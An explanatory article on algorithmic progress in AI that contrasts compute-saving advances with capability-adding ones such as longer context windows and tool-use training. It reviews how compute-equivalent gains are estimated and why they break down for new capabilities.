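# Algorithmic advances in AI that save compute and those that add capabilities: longer context windows and training for tool use

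## Two ways an algorithm can improve an AI model

AI models improve when their developers spend more computation on training them, give them more or better data, or find better algorithms, which are the procedures for learning from the data and running the finished model. Some better algorithms, called efficiency advances, let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. Others, called capability-adding advances, let a model do a task that the older method could not do at any practical amount of computation, such as taking in a whole codebase (all the files of a computer program) at once or operating a web browser.

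Saving compute and adding capabilities are the ends of a range, and many techniques fall between them. One technique can also do both. A design that uses less compute per word may make it practical to process book-length inputs for the first time. The labels therefore describe a technique's effects better than the technique itself.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report, defines a token as a word, a character or sometimes part of a word. On average, a token is somewhat shorter than an English word. The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, then adds it to the input for the next prediction. To write a paragraph, it repeats this step a hundred times or more.

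The model contains a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture (overall network design) that dates from 2017. Its characteristic part is the attention mechanism, which lets the network give more importance to some parts of the input than to others when it makes a prediction.

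In pre-training, the first stage, developers have the model predict each next token in a very large corpus of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. The original transformer learned from around two billion tokens; by 2023, according to Bengio, training sets had passed three trillion. Pre-training now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it is trained only to continue text. It may well answer a question with more questions, because the corpus contains many lists of questions.

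Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and the procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as requiring a moderate amount of compute and a lot of labour, whereas pre-training traditionally uses most of the compute.

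Running the trained model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed, but each token still takes computation, and developers have found that using more computation at this stage improves results. A model can use it to write out a long "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) cites two studies in which capability grew roughly with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in compute produced about the same improvement as the one before.

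The usual measure of the size of a training effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, excluding inference. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) Notable models of 2010 took around 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP on average. In 2023 Inflection-2, then the largest model with a publicly reported figure, took 10<sup>25</sup>, ten billion times as much. Bengio and colleagues write that by early 2026 the largest runs had probably exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that training compute for the most compute-intensive models had been growing about fivefold a year.

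The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output all have to fit inside it. A tool call is structured text that the model writes and outside software executes, returning the result to the model as more text. A scaffold is the program that executes tool calls, manages what goes into the context window and determines when to call the model again. An agent is the combination of a model and a scaffold in which the model chooses and takes a series of actions toward a goal.

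### A test score and a train ticket

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the model answers 70% of the questions on a science test correctly. (The numbers here are only for illustration.) Then a researcher finds a better architecture, and a model that uses it reaches the same 70% with half the compute, 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developer can save the other half, or use the full 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model roughly as good as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on the old architecture, provided the factor of two holds at that larger size. Either way, the old architecture could have matched the result with more compute, so the advance is easy to express as an amount of compute.

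Next, the developer wants the model to buy a train ticket, but the model can only describe how to buy one online. The developer writes a scaffold that shows the model the contents of a web page and turns its tool calls into clicks and keystrokes. The developer then post-trains the model on thousands of browsing tasks, rewarding it whenever it puts the right ticket in the basket. After this training, the model reads the page, calls for a click, reads the next page, fills in a date, and continues until it finishes the task or gets stuck.

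An algorithmic advance can be measured by how many times more pre-training the old method would have needed to achieve the same result. That factor can't be given if no practical amount would have been enough. A pre-training run ten times larger, for example, would presumably have produced a model that better described how to buy a ticket. The model still would not have bought one, because its text output was not connected to a browser and it had never practised acting on a page and seeing the result.

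This example is slightly oversimplified. The pre-training corpus includes web pages and software manuals, so a large base model with the same scaffold and a careful prompt might make a few correct clicks without any training for the task. The scaffold is also ordinary software and involves no training. It is disputed whether "could not do at all" is accurate in cases like this, and so whether the distinction is real.

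The distinction matters because many forecasts and some laws count compute. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse start from training compute, which has grown about 4.5-fold a year in notable frontier runs, and multiply that growth by an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year. The product, 13.5, is the yearly growth in what they call effective training compute (roughly, compute adjusted for better algorithms), which they state as "over 10x". They then introduce post-training enhancements, including tool use, better prompting and scaffolding, as ways to bring out new capabilities in a base model. But they convert all of these into a further efficiency gain of 3-fold a year, based on an informal estimate by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and arrive at yearly growth of more than 30-fold.

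The same techniques therefore add new capabilities but are counted as a multiple of compute. This conversion is reasonable for better prompting that raises a test score, because some larger model would have reached that score without it. For tool use, it is much harder to say what the factor of 3 means, since tripling pre-training does not enable a model to open a browser. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute grew between a hundred thousand and a million times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released about four years apart. They raise the figure to nearly ten million when they include post-training enhancements, so the conversion accounts for between a tenfold and a hundredfold increase.

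Laws that use compute thresholds have a related difficulty. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties for models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. If a better architecture halves the compute needed to train a given model, regulators can at least estimate the change and adjust the threshold. But if a developer trains an existing model to act in a browser, its total training compute may barely rise, even though the model can now do things it could previously only describe. Bengio observes that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model a lot at low cost and are available to actors with few resources.

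### Techniques in the middle of the range

In one well-known case, a change of prompt appeared to add an ability without any additional training. Language models were poor at adding large numbers, but their accuracy jumped when researchers prompted them to work step by step. Bengio and colleagues contrast this jump with the gradual improvement one might have expected from larger models. However, Bengio notes in an earlier account that the prompt worked only on models above a certain size. The ability therefore needed both the technique and the compute, and there seems to be no principled way to divide the credit between them. Part of the jump may also come from the scoring, since some abilities that seem to appear suddenly turn out to grow more smoothly when researchers use a measure that gives credit for partial success.

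Other advances, such as new architectures, can both save compute and add a capability. Bengio singles out selective state space models, a rival to the transformer, as possibly more efficient once researchers have tested them properly. He also places them in the trend toward longer contexts, such as books and large software projects. Such a model would mainly save compute for a developer with short inputs, but someone with a million lines of code to check might not be able to use a model for the job without it.

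Chains of thought are harder to classify. Training a model to reason at length raises its scores on existing tests of mathematics and science, and one can ask how much extra pre-training would have produced the same scores. *AI software progress*, a page collecting the research organisation Epoch AI's work on algorithms, lists an analysis of this question, which concluded that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Because the amount of compute it is worth varies so much from one test to another, reasoning training does not have a single efficiency factor.

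### How the International AI Safety Report lists the two kinds

The plainest official statement of the distinction is in the earliest of the three editions, from May 2024. Bengio reported that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. He then gave two examples of advances that are "not best understood as increasing compute efficiency". One was the set of techniques that had greatly enlarged context windows, and the other was post-training that lets systems use tools and take actions in the world without human assistance.

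The full edition of January 2025 distinguishes the two. Bengio estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and separately lists innovations "across other dimensions", which include more contextual information for each query, tool use, and better use of compute at deployment. He adds that these are less well measured and often less well understood. Tool access appears again a few lines later among the low-cost enhancements after pre-training, which suggests that the categories are loose.

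The February 2026 edition reduces the distinction to one sentence, in which Bengio and colleagues write that algorithmic advances improve how efficiently compute turns into performance and "can also enable qualitatively new capabilities". They no longer give longer context and tool use as examples, and they discuss tools in a separate passage on agents. They also define efficiency more broadly, so that a model now counts as more efficient if it needs less training compute or less inference compute for the same performance. This matters when comparing the editions, because a model can need less compute to train but more to run.

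All three editions give a yearly rate for efficiency gains but none for new capabilities. The rate was 1.5 to 3 times a year in the first edition, about 3 times in the second (with a note that this was among the less certain figures) and 2 to 6 times in the third. Because only efficiency has a number, people could easily come to treat it as the whole of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI partly does this. Its description of the field mentions both improvements that can dramatically increase what AI systems are capable of and those that reach "the same capabilities with less computation", but it then tracks the second kind.

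The 2026 edition illustrates efficiency with two OpenAI models. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. This is a fair example of better performance from less training compute. But Epoch AI attributes the reduction in training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 can also write a chain of thought before it answers, which GPT-4.5 did not do, and the extra compute this takes at inference offsets some of the saving in training. A good part of the improvement also came from post-training, which Bengio had used two years earlier to illustrate advances that add capabilities.

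## How gains in compute efficiency are measured

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but comparing two models does not give a rate of progress. To measure an improvement, researchers have to estimate how well the older method would have done with more compute. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI algorithms improve comes from that estimate.

### From a score to an amount of compute

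The calculation starts from a performance curve S(C), the score S that a method reaches when developers use it to train a model with C FLOP. On many tests the score rises by roughly the same number of points each time compute grows tenfold, except near the bottom and the top of the scale. Suppose an old method follows this invented curve:

S(C) = 20 + 15 · log<sub>10</sub>(C / 10<sup>23</sup>) percent

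Suppose a model's score rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute, so that a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP scores 20% and one trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP scores 35%. A developer adds a new technique, keeps compute at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and gets 44%. Without the technique, scoring 24 points above the first model would take 24/15, or 1.6, tenfold increases in compute, to about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the ratio C'/C, where C' is the compute the old method would have needed and C is the compute actually used. In this example, the CEG is about 4.

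Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. The developer spent 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and got a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the model's effective compute is 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The figure is relative to the old method, so comparing with a different method would give a different figure.

Small errors in the curve greatly change the CEG. If the old method gained 10 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, the same nine-point improvement would give a CEG of 8. Noise in the test also affects the result. With the original slope, a score of 42% would give a CEG of 2.9 and 46% would give 5.4. If the old curve levelled off at 40%, C' would not exist and the CEG would be undefined.

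The CEG can also change with scale, in which case the advance is called scale-dependent. Suppose the new method gains 24 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 15, and both methods score 20% at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The CEG is then 1 at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, 4 at 10<sup>24</sup> and 16 at 10<sup>25</sup>. If the new method instead scored nine points higher than the old one at every scale, the CEG would always be 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a CEG function, which gives the gain between two methods at each amount of compute, from a CEG multiplier, which is the value of that function for one model. Most published estimates are CEG multipliers.

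### Estimates of the yearly rate

Most estimates for the whole field come from records of past models. One approach is to fix a score, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the compute they needed fell. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition, using the performance of AlexNet, a landmark neural network from 2012, as the fixed score. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary of the result, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving roughly every 15 months.

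The approach assumes little about how compute and performance are related, but few models score near any given level, and developers often don't publish their training compute. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in 2026, gives an example of how this can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a monthly trend would imply a gain of about 240 million-fold a year. Aaron Scher (2025) fitted many such trends for language models and found a median gain of 16-fold a year. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

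The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to compute and release date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted such a model to data on hundreds of language models and found that pre-training efficiency rose about 3-fold a year. Bengio reported this rate in the same year as a halving of the required compute every eight months. From 2012 to 2023, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total. The 95% interval for the yearly rate, recalculated on newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

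Their model assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is clearly false, as Ho acknowledges in the review for Epoch AI. If the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods, it is hard to tell whether compute or methods made their models better. Parker Whitfill (2025) argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower for this reason. Yet Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated a rate of about 3-fold a year in their own statistical analysis.

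Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from algorithms more carefully. They first combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. Then they assumed that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where k is the slope of the curve and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Within each family the developers had used the same training recipe at four sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

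The slope k has the same role here as the 15 points in the invented example, and it causes the same difficulty. The estimate is 5-fold a year with the slope of the first LLaMA family, 4-fold with that of LLaMA 2, and 20-fold with that of LLaMA 3.1, whose curve is flatter. Ho and colleagues do not know why LLaMA 3.1 differs. They trust it less than the others but had no strong reason to leave it out. Two other calculations in the same paper gave central estimates of 10-fold and 20-fold a year.

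After reviewing these results for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that progress is around 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

| Estimate | Approach | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020), image recognition | fixed score | 1.7× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | fixed score | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
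| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× (range over three model families) |
| Epoch AI's review (2026) | judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The later studies use different data and methods, and some include part of the gains from post-training, so their higher central estimates do not show that progress has sped up. None captures the post-training gains fully, because developers publish so little about post-training compute. The main evidence for a rate of several-fold a year is that different approaches agree on it. Another comparison in the Epoch AI review also supports this rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Based on the relationship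 between compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models, this improvement implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

If compute efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it should have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, according to the Epoch AI review. DeepSeek-V3 has a newer form of attention and a different internal layout, but the two models look too similar for these changes to explain a gain that large.

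Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by experiment. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, they replaced one component at a time with an older version. The newer activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) improved compute efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding the order of the tokens improved it by a factor of 1.44. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Applying it before the attention step instead of after gave a factor of 1.87, while a newer form of normalisation gave only 1.09. Different schedules for the size of the training steps made less than 5% difference.

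Multiplying these factors together does not give the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues expected from the separate results that undoing four of the changes together would multiply the compute needed by 3.43, but it did so by only 1.33. The older components worked better together than inside a modern design, so testing one component at a time overstates what each contributed. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers would overstate progress in the same way.

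They then compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained both at a range of sizes, using from about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP up to about 10<sup>18</sup> for transformers and just under 10<sup>17</sup> for LSTMs. They measured the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

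The mathematics of the two curves explains why the gap widens. For each design, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A · C<sup>−α</sup>

The constant 1.9 is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues give α as 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows that the transformer's CEG grows in proportion to C<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup>, or about C<sup>0.39</sup>. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4, and the eight such increases from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP multiply it more than a thousandfold. The older version of the transformer has an α of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the newer components add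 nearly the same small factor at any size.

The paper identifies one other advance whose value depends strongly on scale, a better way to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations give similar results at around 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, but by 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP the newer one improves compute efficiency by a factor of nearly 10.

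These results give a total gain over the LSTM of 21,400-fold when extended to 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute frontier of 2025. The switch to the transformer accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10. All other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.5, most of which is an estimate from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

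The original calculation gives a 6,930-fold gain up to 2023, about a third of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found. The 2026 revision slightly raises the gain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold, but lowers the total for 2023 to 3,360-fold. The remaining factor of 6 or 7 may come from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or many small changes that nobody has tested.

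These totals depend on extending the LSTM's curve about five or six orders of magnitude beyond any LSTM in the experiments, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding fixed the result measured at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Part of the gap may also come from tuning, because researchers have spent years finding the best training settings for transformers and know far less about how to scale LSTMs. The experiments were small because resources were limited, and the final runs took three days on eight chips. They are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, at least over the range tested, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 20,000.

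Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already suggested, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that the gain from the transformer depended on scale. They sorted advances into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, and in their experiments the newer encoding of token order and a form of normalisation each gave a gain of about 1.7-fold. This classification may change as researchers test more model sizes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The estimates are 7-fold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had counted this advantage as a constant factor of 2.

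When an algorithm saves more compute at larger scales, the yearly rate of efficiency gains depends on the baseline. If developers had adopted the transformer and invented nothing else, but trained larger models every year, their algorithms would still seem to improve each year relative to the LSTM, because larger models benefit more from the transformer. In the projection by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers with the same design gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM, but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer after the initial factor of 2.

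A rate measured while training compute was growing more than fourfold a year may not hold if compute stops growing. Using the original figures, Forethought calculates that if developers had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the transformer.

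### Gains that come from better data

"Algorithmic progress" usually refers to the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of this remainder comes from better training data. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. They now filter the text heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and add text written by other models, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. The review for Epoch AI finds the argument plausible and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

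Training on text from other models can make the measured gains very large. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a bigger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold. But that figure counts only the compute used to train the small model, which could not exist without the large one. Distillation also reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of capability without raising the highest level that a given amount of compute can reach. Some estimates that exclude distilled models for this reason still show fast progress, so distillation cannot fully explain the gains.

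*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) directly compares the effects of data and model design. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better text increased compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better recipes increased it by a factor of 3.7.

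The paper describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding their effects accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But if the gains multiplied, the newest text and the newest recipe together would produce about a 44-fold gain. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As with the components of the transformer, combining improvements seems to yield less than their separately measured gains would imply.

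Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below the 3-fold of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their models were too small to benefit fully from techniques that help at large scale or with long inputs. They used one recipe and one text collection for each year, which may not have been the best available, and they did not test synthetic text or material that companies pay experts to write. A coding benchmark might also have given quite different figures. In addition, their period begins after the switch to the transformer, which accounts for most of the gain in the calculation by Gundlach and colleagues.

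Data's large share of the efficiency gains may not hold for the biggest models. A small model can learn from only a limited amount of text, so the quality of that text matters more, whereas a large model may do better with more text even if much of it is poor. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering works best. The gain from cleaner text would then fall with scale, whereas the gain from the transformer rises.

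Scale dependence and better data are compatible explanations, and each accounts for something the other does not. Models kept improving in the year before the Epoch AI review even though training compute grew little, which Ho finds easier to explain with better data than with scale dependence.

### Checking the yearly figures against a cheaper GPT-2

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), disputes two of the best-known yearly figures. He thinks the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is mostly an artifact of their method, which he says counts gains from training ever larger transformers as gains from new algorithms. A commenter replied that the data include many post-2018 models of different sizes and dates, so the method should in principle be able to separate the two effects. But the commenter conceded that compute and date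 are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

The other figure comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have improved about 16,000-fold over the seven years Amodei had worked on transformer models. Byrnes does not find this credible and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, and problems in connecting them might cut the share of their capacity that it uses from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then bring the share back to 60%, someone could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but the extra chips are already counted in the company's growth in compute.

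Published figures for large training runs give this some support. One commenter listed a share of 30% for a run in 2019 and around 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024, a small change for five years of engineering. But Amodei was giving a current rate, which could be higher than in earlier years. Byrnes accepts that Amodei may have meant this, but doubts that it makes much difference. Byrnes also says he has no experience training language models.

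As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's program for training a small language model cheaply. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to Karpathy, a training run costs about $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this division:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
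- 2.5-fold from software that suits the hardware better
- 8-fold from better data

The hardware factor follows from an estimate that computation per dollar grows 30% a year. Byrnes guessed the other three factors to fit the total, so the example cannot confirm his account, but it does limit how large the algorithmic gain at this level can be. The hardware and software factors lower the cost without reducing the number of operations. Removing them leaves a 40-fold gain in compute efficiency, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured, and both figures are for small models that can benefit little from scale-dependent advances.

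Byrnes leaves some advances out of the calculation. He thinks the techniques behind long context windows are probably very important, but he could not find a way to express their effect as a factor. He also excludes reasoning, tools and training on human feedback, because "efficiency" does not really describe those changes.

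## When an advance cannot be expressed as an efficiency gain

A compute-equivalent gain depends on C', the training compute the old method would have needed to match the new score. For several of the advances that Byrnes leaves out, C' does not exist on some tasks, and on others it is too large to be a useful description of the technique.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Suppose a test asks for the current price of a train ticket, which changes during the day and appears only on a live web page. A model without a browser scores 0%, barring lucky guesses, whether it was trained with 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because the price did not exist when its developers collected the training text. A model that can open the page scores 80%. No amount of training compute would bring the model without a browser to 80%, so the CEG is undefined.

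Calling the CEG infinite would not distinguish good methods from poor ones. A browsing method that found the price 5% of the time would have the same infinite CEG as the better method, which finds it 80% of the time.

Suppose the old method does improve with scale, but only by 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in compute, and a new technique adds 20 points to the score of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Matching that score without the technique would take twenty tenfold increases, so C' is 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP, far beyond any existing training run, and the CEG is 10<sup>20</sup>. On a test where the old method gains 15 points per tenfold increase, the same 20 points would give a CEG of about 22. The technique adds the same number of points on both tests, so the CEG of 10<sup>20</sup> mostly reflects how little extra training compute helps on the first.

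*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) for techniques applied after pre-training, using other researchers' published results. One case is Minerva, a model for mathematics and science. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, had it answer each problem many times, and submitted the most common answer. Assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, Davidson and colleagues got a CEG of 1,200,000 on a hard mathematics test and 6 on an easier one. They call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the linear assumption is wrong.

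The size of the gain also depends on which score is held fixed. Davidson and colleagues point out that the gain could equally well be defined as the compute a developer saves by using the new technique to match the old score. Suppose that, in the example with the 1-point slope, scores with the technique rise by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. A model with the technique could then match the old score with a hundredth of the compute, which is a gain of 100 by this definition, compared with 10<sup>20</sup> by the other.

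A technique may have no single CEG, even when every estimate is reasonable. Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to call a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translation system and a calendar. It beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues therefore put its CEG above 20 on those tests. They found no significant improvement on translation, even though the model could call a translation system, so its CEG there is 1.

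An average of Toolformer's efficiency gains across tests depends as much on the choice of tests as on Toolformer. If the gain is a factor of 20 on one mathematics test and 1 (no gain) on one translation test, the geometric mean, which is the usual average for factors, is about 4.5. With three such translation tests instead of one, it falls to about 2.1.

Other problems with the CEG are ordinary measurement errors. Researchers sometimes have to compare models with different designs and training data. They may also use a large model trained on too little text for its size, which makes scaling look less useful than it is and so inflates the CEG. People who invent a technique also tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. Controlled experiments could largely fix these errors, but they could not find a C' for the live ticket price example.

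### The case for treating new capabilities separately

Efficiency measurements also miss advances made before the measurements began. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that their 44-fold gain does not include the advance made by AlexNet itself, which performed at a level no earlier system had reached. They list this as a major limitation of their work, and they think new capabilities are probably a larger part of algorithmic progress than the efficiency gains they could observe.

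They reason that the first system to do something often depends on a breakthrough that greatly reduces the compute required. Nobody sees the reduction, because nobody trains the older system at the enormous scale it would have needed. For example, they guess that a scaled-up version of DQN, a 2013 method for learning to play video games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as the later Go program AlphaGo, or more, to play Go equally well.

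If the comparison goes back to brute-force search, which tries possibilities one by one, the ratio becomes enormous and may not mean much. Hernandez and Brown recommend then looking at the whole graph of performance against compute instead of reducing it to one number.

The factor of 1,000 is a guess about an experiment that nobody ran, so it is weak evidence about how much progress consists of new capabilities. It also does not quite support treating new capabilities as a separate category, because Hernandez and Brown regard a new capability as a very large, unobserved efficiency gain. They suggest estimating such gains by extending the older method's curve. This could work for DQN if its play improved steadily with compute, but a curve that stays at zero cannot be extended to 80%.

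A scaffold can let a model execute code, store memories or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues argue that the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is not meaningful when no model could do the task without a scaffold, so they give no CEG for agents that play the video game Minecraft or operate chemistry equipment.

They do give a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) for LATS, a scaffold in which the model tries several actions at each step, checks the results and continues from the most promising. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 without it. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 10 times as much compute, so the CEG is above 10. Models can write short programs without a scaffold, so the old method has a curve of performance against training compute on this task, whereas it has none for handling laboratory equipment.

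In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sorts algorithmic progress into five groups and gives no efficiency figure for two of them, for different reasons. As he understands it, the original transformer could in principle take an input of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. The methods that make long context windows practical remove this obstacle, which doesn't show up in a count of arithmetic operations. Byrnes doesn't rule out that these methods could be given an efficiency factor. He considers whether Amodei might credit them with a gain of more than 100-fold, and is sceptical, but can't settle the question.

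Byrnes objects to the unit used to measure the other group of advances. This group includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reasoning, tool use and multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text).

### The case for counting everything as compute

A commenter on Byrnes's post disagreed about this second group, arguing that fine-tuning, RLHF and reasoning training have raised benchmark scores so strongly that a much smaller model with this training can match a larger model without it. That would make the training an efficiency gain by definition. The survey by Davidson and colleagues gives a clear example. A 1.3-billion-weight version of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, beat the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on three language tests.

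Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI also defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. He gives the first reasoning models as an example and lists an estimate that they brought roughly a 10-fold gain on two benchmarks of science and mathematics. Byrnes, by contrast, includes reasoning among the changes that he says cannot really be quantified this way.

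There are good reasons to prefer a single unit. Forecasters want to add up all the sources of progress, and leaving out post-training because it is hard to convert amounts to giving it a gain of zero. C' can also be valid even if no one could afford that much compute, just as an engineer can say that a candle would need to be a million times brighter to match a lighthouse even if no one plans to build one.

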